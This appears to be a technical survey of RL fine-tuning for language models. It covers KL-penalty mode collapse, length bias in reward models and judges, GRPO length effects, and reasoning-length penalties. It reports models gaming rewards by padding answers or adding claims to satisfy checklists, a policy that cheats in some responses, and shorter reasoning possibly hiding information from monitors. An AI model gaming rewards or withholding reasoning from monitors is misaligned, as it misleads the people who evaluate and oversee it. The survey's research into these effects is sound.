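Suppose a question has two good answers, and the reference model gives one 60% of the time and the other 10%. Its remaining answers are wrong and get a reward of 0. If both good answers get a reward of 1, the optimal policy keeps their ratio at 6 to 1 for every β. If the rarer one gets 1.1 instead, the ratio depends heavily on β. The table shows the rarer answer's share of the total probability of the two good answers.

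| β | Equal rewards | Rarer answer earns 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 31% |
| 0.056 | 14% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 14% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 99.97% |

At β = 0.01, the extra 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. The other answer has a probability of only 0.03%, so the policy has collapsed in practice, though not in the sense of the first proof. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two answers are equally likely only when β equals their difference in reward divided by their difference in log-probability under the reference model, here 0.1/log 6. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the extra 0.1 would multiply the odds by more than 10⁴³. A learned reward model can easily be off by 0.1, so a policy may drop a good answer because of noise.

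When rewards are equal, the case for calling the result collapse is weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues count an optimum as varied only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. By that standard, the 6-to-1 split is a failure even though training preserved the starting ratio. The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes a weaker claim than the title, describing concentration only as a tendency under common settings.

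*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives another proof, which relies on the size of the penalty. It studies models rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers, which encourages them to give the same answer every time. It proves that if a model forces agreement by collapsing its reasoning, the KL penalty is proportional to the reasoning's length. The proof assumes that collapse changes a fixed share of the tokens, but a switch of method may depend on only a few, like the 38 substituted tokens that tripled accuracy in the Qwen Pilot Team's experiment.

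Developers set β higher when the risk of collapse is higher. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them, because editing is more prone to collapse. For a reward gap of 0.1, doubling β reduces the factor by which the odds change from 22,000 to 148.

### Forward and reverse KL

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL. Some training code mistakenly applies the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The same names apply when π_ref is replaced by a target policy that the model should match, and textbooks describe the reverse KL as mode-seeking and the forward KL as mass-covering.

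Suppose the target has two equal peaks, at −3 and 3, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model can produce only a single bell curve. The reverse KL heavily penalizes outputs that the target almost never gives, so it is lowest when the model's curve covers one peak and misses the other. The forward KL heavily penalizes missing anything the target gives, so it is lowest for a wide curve centered at 0, with a standard deviation of 3.2. That curve covers both peaks but also produces many values near 0, which the target almost never gives.

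A model that could produce two peaks would match the target exactly under either divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore argue that mode-seeking is a poor explanation for collapse in language models, which can represent very complicated distributions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), however, attribute collapse to the reverse KL in *Beyond Mode Collapse*. Their derivation drops the reference model and lets the weight on variety go to zero, so its target is the highest-scoring output alone. But when several outputs tie for the highest score, a policy that concentrates on one of them does no better than a policy that varies among them.

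Changing the penalty from reverse to forward KL also changes the optimum. In the two-answer example with unequal rewards and β = 0.01, the rarer answer's share is 94% under the forward penalty, compared with 99.97% under the reverse penalty. With equal rewards, the odds stay at 6 to 1 under both.

### When every correct answer earns the same reward

A 0-or-1 automatic check removes small differences in reward between correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, May 2026) analyzes what the KL penalty does in this case. The natural target is the filtered model, which is the reference model with wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up in proportion. Of all policies that are always correct, it is the closest to the reference model. In the two-answer example, it gives the good answers probabilities of 86% and 14%.

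Dymetman proves that the penalized optimum approaches the filtered model as β shrinks, but argues that the standard objective can never target the filtered model directly. The reverse KL from a policy to the filtered model is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a wrong answer, as every ordinary language model does. This is correct, but two policies can behave almost identically even when the divergence between them is infinite. At β = 0.1, the penalized optimum in the example gives wrong answers a total probability of 0.002% and otherwise matches the filtered model.

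The more serious problem arises when the network can't represent the filtered model. Suppose the reference model uses two methods equally often, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%. The filtered model drops the failed attempts, so it uses the methods 53% and 47% of the time. If the network can choose a method but can't tell which attempts will fail, it can raise its accuracy only by using the better method more often. The methods then have average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, and at β = 0.01 the optimum favors the better one by 22,000 to 1.

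In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a general result of this kind for strategies, their term for groups of solutions that training tends to reinforce together. If the gap in reward between the two best strategies is large enough relative to β, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on one strategy. The same holds if the penalty uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL, instead of KL itself.

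A larger β reduces this pressure but lowers accuracy. Dymetman calculates that, if the model could represent the optimum, getting 90% of answers correct would require β = 0.23 when the reference model is right 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 when it is right half the time. With a much smaller β, the optimum has near-perfect accuracy, which a limited model may reach only by repeating a few safe answers.

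Dymetman tests this on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The trained model's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it can't copy the first. The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0, and lower entropy means less variety.

| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
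| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The model's limits explain the fall from nine correct sequences to three. To always be correct, the model must be able to infer the first token from the middle one, which leaves one usable sequence for each middle token. But those limits don't explain the further fall to one. A policy that divides its probability among 000, 111 and 222 in the reference model's proportions is also always correct, and it is closer to the reference model than a policy that produces only one of them, so it has a higher objective value at every β. The training procedure must have failed to find it.

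Dymetman found the same kind of failure even in a model that could represent the filtered model exactly. This model collapsed when β was small, but starting it from a solution found with a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

### Collapse during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show how training can cause collapse even when the best answers earn the same reward. If gradient descent adjusts the score of each answer directly, then

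rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁·a₁ − p₂·a₂,

where p is an answer's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average. When two answers have the same positive advantage, the more likely one gains faster because the policy produces it more often.

In the two-answer example with equal rewards, treating the wrong answers as a single outcome, the odds would rise from 6:1 to about 33:1 as wrong answers fell from 30% to 1%. The growth slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks toward zero, though Sinha and colleagues describe the growth as exponential.

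The formula only accounts for average reward. A KL penalty adds a pull toward the optimum, which in this small example would eventually restore the odds to 6 to 1. But the pull is proportional to β, so if β is small, training may end long before that happens.

In the path-finding experiments of Wang and colleagues, variety kept falling even after accuracy on the training problems reached 100%. They prove that, without a penalty, the basic algorithm they study is equivalent to fine-tuning the model on the correct paths it has just produced. A path that happens to come up more often in one round therefore becomes more likely in the next. The KL penalty counteracted this but reduced accuracy, as described earlier. Q-learning, which trains the model to predict the future reward of each step, preserved variety at full accuracy when the model also received rewards for individual steps.

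GX-Chen and colleagues observed an extreme case when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across several values of β, the model ended up giving only one number in all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty. Most settled on 1, which the reference model favored. The optimum can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because with equal rewards it never favors the answer that was rarer at the start. Those runs are good evidence that the course of training caused at least some of the collapse.

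A KL penalty does preserve variety in some settings. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) describes a problem with 100 possible actions and two separate groups of rewarded ones. GRPO covered both groups with any KL penalty above zero. In self-distillation, a copy of the model is given a correct answer and guides the model's own attempt token by token. This method collapsed onto one group whatever the strength of the penalty, because its optimum already favors answers that resemble the most common correct ones.

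They found a similar difference between self-distillation and GRPO when training Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs, with a KL penalty for both methods. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Self-distillation did well with one attempt but gained little from extra attempts, while GRPO gained much more. Self-distillation also failed completely on harder graphs that required less common routes.

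The penalty looks less useful in mathematics. Huang, Xu and Li trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on the 2026 AIME, a competition with 30 problems. GRPO reached 43.3% accuracy with or without a KL penalty, and in long runs the accuracy of both versions eventually fell sharply. They then gave the model hints toward four different methods for each training problem and added a term to keep the methods' likelihoods growing at similar rates. Accuracy rose to 56.7%, and pass@128 was 32.6 percentage points higher than with earlier methods. The hints alone brought no gain, so the balancing term probably mattered. However, the gain in accuracy amounts to only about four of the 30 problems.

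### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use a different standard for variety in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They want a model to choose between two responses in the same proportions as people do, so if 70% of people prefer one, the model should give it 70% of the time. A KL penalty usually prevents this, even with a perfect reward model.

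At the optimum for β = 1, the trained model's odds of giving one response over another are people's odds of preferring it multiplied by the reference model's odds of giving it. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response, but the reference model favors the other by 99 to 1. The trained model then gives the popular response only 2.3% of the time at β = 1, and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. A β in between would produce 70%, but a pair with different reference odds would need a different β. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the model virtually ignores minority preferences, preference collapse.

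Whether this loss of variety is a failure depends on the question. Matching the proportions of people's preferences makes sense when recommending a drink, but if 30% of people prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, a model shouldn't give that answer 30% of the time. The measurements are also of exact texts, so they may be a poor measure of how often a model expresses each opinion. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect this is because the responses differed in length, since longer texts are less likely.

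### Comparing the remedies

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is matching regularization, which rewards entropy instead of closeness to the reference model. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r), which reproduces the reward model's preferences. Matching regularization alone would also make nonsense more likely, so they apply it only to responses whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

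Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by how often the answer appears among the current samples. This inverse-probability scaling cancels the advantage of being common, and the resulting policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, picks a likely good answer z as an anchor and gives every answer y above a quality threshold the reward

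r(z) + β·log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)],

which makes all such answers equally likely at the optimum. The table gives the rarer answer's share in the two-answer example, with β = 0.01 where the method uses it.

| Method | Equal rewards | Rarer answer earns 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|
| Usual KL penalty | 14% | 99.97% |
| Forward KL penalty | 14% | 94% |
| Matching regularization | 50% | 52% |
| Inverse-probability scaling | 50% | 52% |
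| MARA | 50% | 50% |

Matching regularization brought models closer to the reward model's preferences, with some loss of fluency. At β = 1, Llama-2-7B's average divergence from those preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57. For OPT-1.3B, the largest drop was from 1.16 to 0.68. But Llama's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each token it writes, rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and its average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Its reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so by that measure it became less varied even as it matched the preferences more closely.

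Inverse-probability scaling has the largest reported gains. Sinha and colleagues tested it on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems with many valid answers, and measured what share of the valid answers a trained model produced across repeated samples. Both methods included a KL penalty.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 90.0% |
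| Boolean rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

This is strong evidence that the reward signal can limit variety even with a KL penalty. The method needs enough samples to estimate how common each answer is, and with groups of four it recovered only 17.6% of the causal answers. It also works less well with graded rewards. If two excellent answers earn 1 each and a thousand mediocre ones earn 0.1 each, the mediocre answers receive 98% of the probability.

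GX-Chen and colleagues report results for MARA on creative questions, using Qwen3-1.7B. The first column gives the average number of functionally different answers, and the second measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The quality score comes from a reward model that was not used in training.

| Training | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
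| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward KL | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

GRPO's drop in distinct answers could be due to chance, since the standard error is about 0.25. The drop in semantic diversity is clearer, and MARA did not reverse it. MARA's main benefit here was better quality without a loss of distinct answers.

Training can also target the filtered model with the forward KL, because that divergence stays finite. Dymetman cites experiments by Kruszewski and colleagues (2026) in which objectives closer to the forward KL gave more varied but less accurate answers. A limited model may produce many wrong answers in order to cover every correct one. In the three-token example, the model with the lowest forward KL was correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference model.

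The forward KL also requires samples from the target, which are hard to obtain when correct answers are rare. DMPO, a method from Li and colleagues, approximates the forward KL within each group of sampled answers. It computes the share of the group's probability each answer should have given its reward, then penalizes the squared difference from the share the policy gives it. On hard optimization problems, DMPO scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, but this is only indirect evidence of variety.

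DMPO calculates the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. This makes some severe imbalances look small. If two 100-token answers differ by 0.1 in average log-probability, DMPO calculates their shares as 52% and 48%, although one is 22,000 times as likely as the other.

Making rare answers more likely can also weaken the protection the KL penalty was meant to provide. MARA's bonus exactly offsets the extra KL penalty on rare answers above the quality threshold, including answers that score well only because of an error in the reward. Sinha and colleagues warn that more variety can preserve undesirable outputs if the reward favors them. In the earlier example of a model that usually succeeded by honest means, the optimal policy under a small KL penalty cheated in about 1% of responses. Inverse-probability scaling would raise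 that to 50% if it were applied to honest solutions and cheats as two outcomes with the same reward.

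## What do models learn when length stands in for quality or effort?

Developers can count tokens exactly, but they can only estimate quality or effort. A model learns to pad its answers if training rewards length, and to cut material that readers need if training penalizes every token. Length can also affect training even when developers don't intend it to, because many losses are sums or averages over tokens.

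### Reward models that score by length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked in *A Long Way to Go* how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (answers to general questions), Stack (answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with machine-generated preferences). RLHF lengthened the answers in all three. They then compared the rewards of similar-length answers from before and after training to see how much of the gain in reward was unrelated to length.

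In a further experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula,

1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target length. If L is 250, an answer of 250 tokens earns 1, and an answer of 125 or 375 tokens earns 0.5, whatever it contains. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models compared the trained models' answers with those from before RLHF.

| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, RLHF | Win rate, length-only reward |
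|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward reproduced most of the improvement on WebGPT and all of it on the other two datasets. A preference for long answers among the simulated annotators could explain only part of this result. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the original model and kept the longest, those answers were longer than the length-trained model's on WebGPT and RLCD but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Training for length therefore changed more than the length of the answers. The KL penalty seems to have helped, because without it the win rates on these two datasets fell to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty kept the model from reaching the target length by repeating itself, and that it wrote more descriptive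 answers instead.

They traced the growth in length mainly to the reward models, whose scores correlated with length at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. In the data, longer answers won only slightly more often than shorter ones. When they balanced the WebGPT pairs by length, the correlation fell to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation. Changing the shape of the loss would not remove the incentive. Guessing that the longer answer wins is right more often than not in such data, so it does better than chance even under the 0–1 loss.

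Answers can also get longer when no part of the reward refers to length. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies checklist-based rewards, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training. Longer responses satisfied more of the items that ask for something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with the items that ask for something to be absent. This evidence is correlational, but checklists do give models an incentive to add claims, because an extra claim may satisfy another item and lowers the score only if it is wrong and some item checks for the error.

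### Corrections that overshoot

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount of reward per token, which assumes that the bias grows linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tested this assumption by training a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The predicted score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly.

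A linear penalty can't fit such a curve. Suppose the bias adds 0.01 points per token for the first 100 tokens and nothing after that, so answers of 100 and 400 tokens both score 1 point too high. A penalty of 0.01 per token corrects the shorter answer exactly but leaves the longer one 3 points too low. A penalty of 0.004 per token leaves the shorter answer 0.6 points too high and the longer one 0.6 points too low.

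Zhao and colleagues instead trained the reward model to keep its scores uncorrelated with the curve that the small network had found. They measured the accuracy of a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B separately for pairs in which people preferred the longer response and pairs in which people preferred the shorter one.

| Correction | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred | All pairs |
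|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Linear penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

The linear penalty hardly narrowed the gap, while the fitted curve reduced it from 24 points to 8. Overall accuracy stayed about the same because the longer response was preferred in 58% of the test pairs, so a model can get many of them right just by favoring length.

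Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for length by curating the training data, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 477 words). An older model scored the short correct answer above the wrong one no more often than chance, but usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and scored the correct answer above the wrong one less often when the correct answer was padded. Penalizing padding is reasonable, but these models sometimes penalized it so heavily that a wrong answer scored higher than a correct one.

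To correct either bias, Fein and colleagues computed the difference between a reward model's average internal vectors for padded and concise correct answers, then removed the part of each vector that lay in that direction. When the reward models chose the best of 64 responses to held-out prompts, the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt weakened on average from 0.10 to 0.04 on general instructions and from 0.076 to 0.007 on math. Math accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

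Correcting for length can also remove a justified preference for longer responses, since some questions need long answers and users sometimes ask for detail. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sort responses into bins by length and add a penalty to the logistic loss when the distribution of rewards differs between bins. If longer responses are better on average, this penalty lowers their scores unfairly. A second version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses, so preferred responses can score higher overall even if they tend to be longer. In tests with Llama-3-8B, both versions outperformed an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

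### When the judge also prefers length

A judge that favors long answers can make a model seem better when it has only become wordier. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with a baseline's, therefore has a length-controlled version, which estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. If the model and the baseline are equally good, but the model's extra length adds 0.5 to its log-odds of winning, its raw win rate is 62% and its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

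Zhao and colleagues used their reward models to label preference pairs, trained Qwen2.5-7B on those labels with DPO, and measured both win rates.

| Correction to the reward model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Linear penalty | 62.9% | 57.7% | 227 |
| Fitted curve | 67.3% | 62.2% | 174 |

The linear penalty raised one model's raw win rate and lowered its length-controlled win rate, each by about a point, which could be noise. With the other model, Gemma2-9B, it raised both measures slightly. The fitted curve improved both measures for both models while cutting length by about 30%, so its benefit doesn't depend on which measure is used.

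Length control has its own blind spot, because it can't tell padding from useful detail. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) takes a different approach for prompts that call for a brief reply. Its benchmark, YapBench, sets a minimal sufficient answer for each prompt and measures

max(0, response length − minimal length).

The benchmark scores length with a hinge function, so a response shorter than the minimal answer gets the same perfect score as one of exactly that length. The benchmark therefore detects padding but not missing content.

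### Shorter answers that sound more certain

Training can make a model worse in other ways even when it succeeds in shortening the model's responses. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and reduced the reward by λ/100 per token. They trained four models at each of three values of λ.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
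|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Models trained with a length penalty wrote 17% less, made many more factual errors and expressed more certainty. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. Neither multiple-choice accuracy nor the models' tendency to give in to a user's wrong suggestion changed by a statistically significant amount. The models may have expressed more confidence because expressions of doubt take up tokens and reward models tend to give them lower scores. Fein and colleagues found that an expression of uncertainty in a correct answer lowered reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points.

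Length is only one of several surface features a model can exploit. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. A model that can no longer gain reward through length may exploit one of the others instead.

The usual test of a correction can miss such problems. Lamparth and colleagues examined a published nonlinear correction that reduced the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now tended to give shorter ones higher scores, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original one.

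For example, a reward model might score two answers to an easy question, 50 and 100 tokens long, and two answers to a hard question, 400 and 450 tokens long. It gives both easy answers 1 and both hard answers 2, so it has no length bias within either question. But across all four answers, the fitted reward rises by 0.0028 per token. A correction that subtracts 0.0028 for each token removes the overall correlation, but it also makes the longer answer to each question score 0.14 lower than the shorter one. Training compares responses to the same prompt, so the corrected reward pushes the model to write less.

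Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can establish that a correction worked, even if the true rewards are known, because the result also depends on which responses the model writes after training. They surveyed 30 published corrections for reward bias and found that none included enough evidence to show that the bias had disappeared rather than moved to another feature. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select responses, then checking the resulting responses for accuracy, confidence and flattery as well as length.

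### Adding up or averaging over tokens

In DPO, the reward of a response is β times the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, log[π/π_ref]. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-ratio of every token in the dataset's responses by 0.01. A 400-token response gains 0.4 in reward and a 100-token response gains 0.1. The preferred response's margin over the other grows by 0.3 if people preferred the longer one and shrinks by 0.3 if they preferred the shorter one, although the model has learned nothing about which is better. When preferred responses are usually longer, as in the data that Zhao and colleagues used, this uniform change lowers the total loss.

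*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, avoids this by averaging the log-ratios instead of summing them. In the example, both responses then gain the same reward and the margin stays at zero. Because averages are much smaller than sums, the report uses a β of 5. This is equivalent to summing with a β of 0.05 for a 100-token response and 0.0125 for a 400-token response. Averaging therefore gives each token of a long response less influence on training.

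*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that summing token log-probabilities has the opposite effect and favors short responses, because every extra token lowers the total. This is true of raw log-probabilities, but DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which falls with length in the same way, so neither long nor short responses have an advantage at the start of training. Lamparth and colleagues also describe verbosity as a recurring result of both DPO and RLHF, which counts against the guide's argument.

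The argument would apply to SimPO, which has no reference model, if SimPO didn't divide each response's summed log-probability by its length. If every token has a log-probability of −1, responses of 100 and 400 tokens have sums of −100 and −400 but the same average, −1.

Length can also affect an average, because predictable padding raises it. Adding 100 tokens with a log-probability of −0.1 each to the 100-token response lowers its sum from −100 to −110 but raises its average from −1 to −0.55. SimPO would score the padded version higher, even if the padding were a stock closing paragraph.

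### Why GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The original formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length.

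When an advantage of −1 is divided by answer length, each token has a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token wrong answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token one. Training therefore discourages stopping at 100 tokens ten times as strongly as continuing, so wrong answers become more likely to continue past that point. For correct answers, the weights are positive, so training favors stopping early.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead. DAPO gives every token in the group equal weight.

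| Method | Divides by | Weight per token, 100-token wrong answer | Weight per token, 1,000-token wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the answer's own length | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| DAPO | all tokens in the group (here 1,100) | −0.0009 | −0.0009 |
| Dr. GRPO | a constant (here 3,000) | −0.0003 | −0.0003 |

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition math with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both methods while rewards were rising. When the gains in reward slowed, responses kept getting longer only under GRPO. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, and its accuracy was no worse. This matters because many researchers had taken steadily longer responses as a sign that a model was learning to reason. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, since Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation.

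Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and found the same bias in all of them. PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, but the code did. They suspect that programmers carried over a habit from pretraining, where every text sample has the same length and the division does no harm.

Researchers disagree about how much this bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that its effect in GRPO is small because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. The arithmetic partly supports this. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, so the push to stop early and the push to continue cancel if right and wrong answers have the same spread of lengths. But if the model can detect that an answer is going badly, the two don't cancel, and it can learn to stop early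 when it is doing well and keep writing when it isn't. The paper finds a stronger bias in GSPO, a related method that uses the probability of a whole response instead of individual tokens.

*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that difficult training problems make responses longer because they produce more wrong answers. But wrong answers don't outweigh right ones just by being more numerous, because each then has a smaller negative advantage. In a group with two right answers and six wrong ones, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the totals cancel. Difficult problems may also need longer answers.

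Other evidence is suggestive but limited. In *R²PO* (2026), a model's wrong answers grew from an average of 281 to 295 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while its correct answers stayed at 212. The test covered only 100 problems, so chance could explain the difference. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than models trained only on right ones, as the theory predicts. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared how the same two kinds of training data affected accuracy. Its results held with the unbiased version of GRPO, so the bias did not account for the differences in accuracy.

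*λ-GRPO* (2025) treats both DAPO and Dr. GRPO as partial fixes and proposes learning the token weights during training. Even with equal weights, a model will write longer responses if they earn more reward.

### One price for easy and hard problems

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers often penalize it directly. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts 0.0005. The table shows how much reward extra reasoning would add on two problems, and how much the penalty would subtract.

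| Problem | Extra tokens | Gain in accuracy | Cost at 0.0005 per token | Cost at 0.0001 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Hard | 1,800 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

At 0.0005 per token, the penalty for the extra reasoning exceeds the gain on both problems, so the model learns to cut that reasoning on both, though the designers wanted it cut only on the first. A penalty of 0.0001 per token gives the result they wanted here, but it would still discourage reasoning on a problem that needs 6,000 more tokens for the same gain of 0.30. No single penalty suits every problem, because the same amount is charged for every token whether or not it is useful.

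*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports this pattern in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Most problems in MATH-500 are much easier than those in AIME, a competition for strong high school students.

| Penalty | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 2,594 | 32.5% | 8,027 |
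| Static, per step | 83.7% | 1,276 | 25.2% | 3,264 |
| Uniform | 86.4% | 2,064 | 32.9% | 6,568 |
| Adaptive | 86.5% | 1,597 | 34.0% | 4,915 |

The static penalty lowered accuracy by 2 points on the easier problems and by over 7 on the harder ones. The adaptive penalty avoided both losses, although it lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 24.4% to 23.3%. Part of its advantage over the static penalty may come from being milder, since the uniform penalty, which shortened reasoning the least, also preserved accuracy. The adaptive penalty's main advantage over the uniform one was that it saved more tokens.

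### Cutting only the wasted reasoning

*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes earlier research in which a model attempted the same question several times, and its shortest attempt was often more reliable than its longest. Because the question was the same, its difficulty can't explain the difference. Researchers use the term "overthinking" for reasoning that continues after it has stopped being useful, such as repeatedly checking an already correct result.

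Several methods try to reduce overthinking without discouraging effort on hard problems. *Think Right* (2025) adjusts the length reward to the difficulty of the task and gives it only for correct answers. If incorrect answers also earned it, the model would get the most reward on problems it can't solve by giving up immediately. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes one method that penalizes long responses more leniently and another that rewards brevity only when all of the model's attempts at a problem are correct. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) likewise penalizes length only on problems the model has already mastered. This shortened reasoning by 20% to 40% with similar or better accuracy, and training on mathematics alone also made the model more concise on other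 tasks.

In *ExpThink* (2026), such training made words that signal hesitation or a change of direction, such as "Wait" and "However", 78.8% less frequent, while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. The method shortened responses by 79.8% on the easiest of five levels of problems and by less on the hardest, though still by 65.4%.

Average length is a crude measure of waste. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that two responses of the same length can contain very different amounts of repetition, which it measures by how much a standard file-compression program can shrink the text.

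### Does shorter reasoning tell a reader less?

People and automated monitors read a model's reasoning to understand its decisions and catch misbehavior. Unlike the penalty in Google's small training run, a length penalty doesn't depend on what the reasoning says, but a model might still save tokens by leaving out the information a monitor needs.

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and three kinds of length pressure. ThinkPrune cuts off every response at a fixed number of tokens and rewards it only if the correct answer has appeared by then. Like the hinge loss, it applies no further pressure once responses fit within the limit. L1, which is unrelated to the L1 penalty on active features, puts a target length in the prompt and subtracts an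 amount proportional to the distance from that target, so a model that finishes early loses reward unless it pads. The third method, a group penalty, always favors shorter responses because it compares each response with others to the same problem. The shortest correct response gets the largest bonus, even if it is only ten tokens shorter than the longest.

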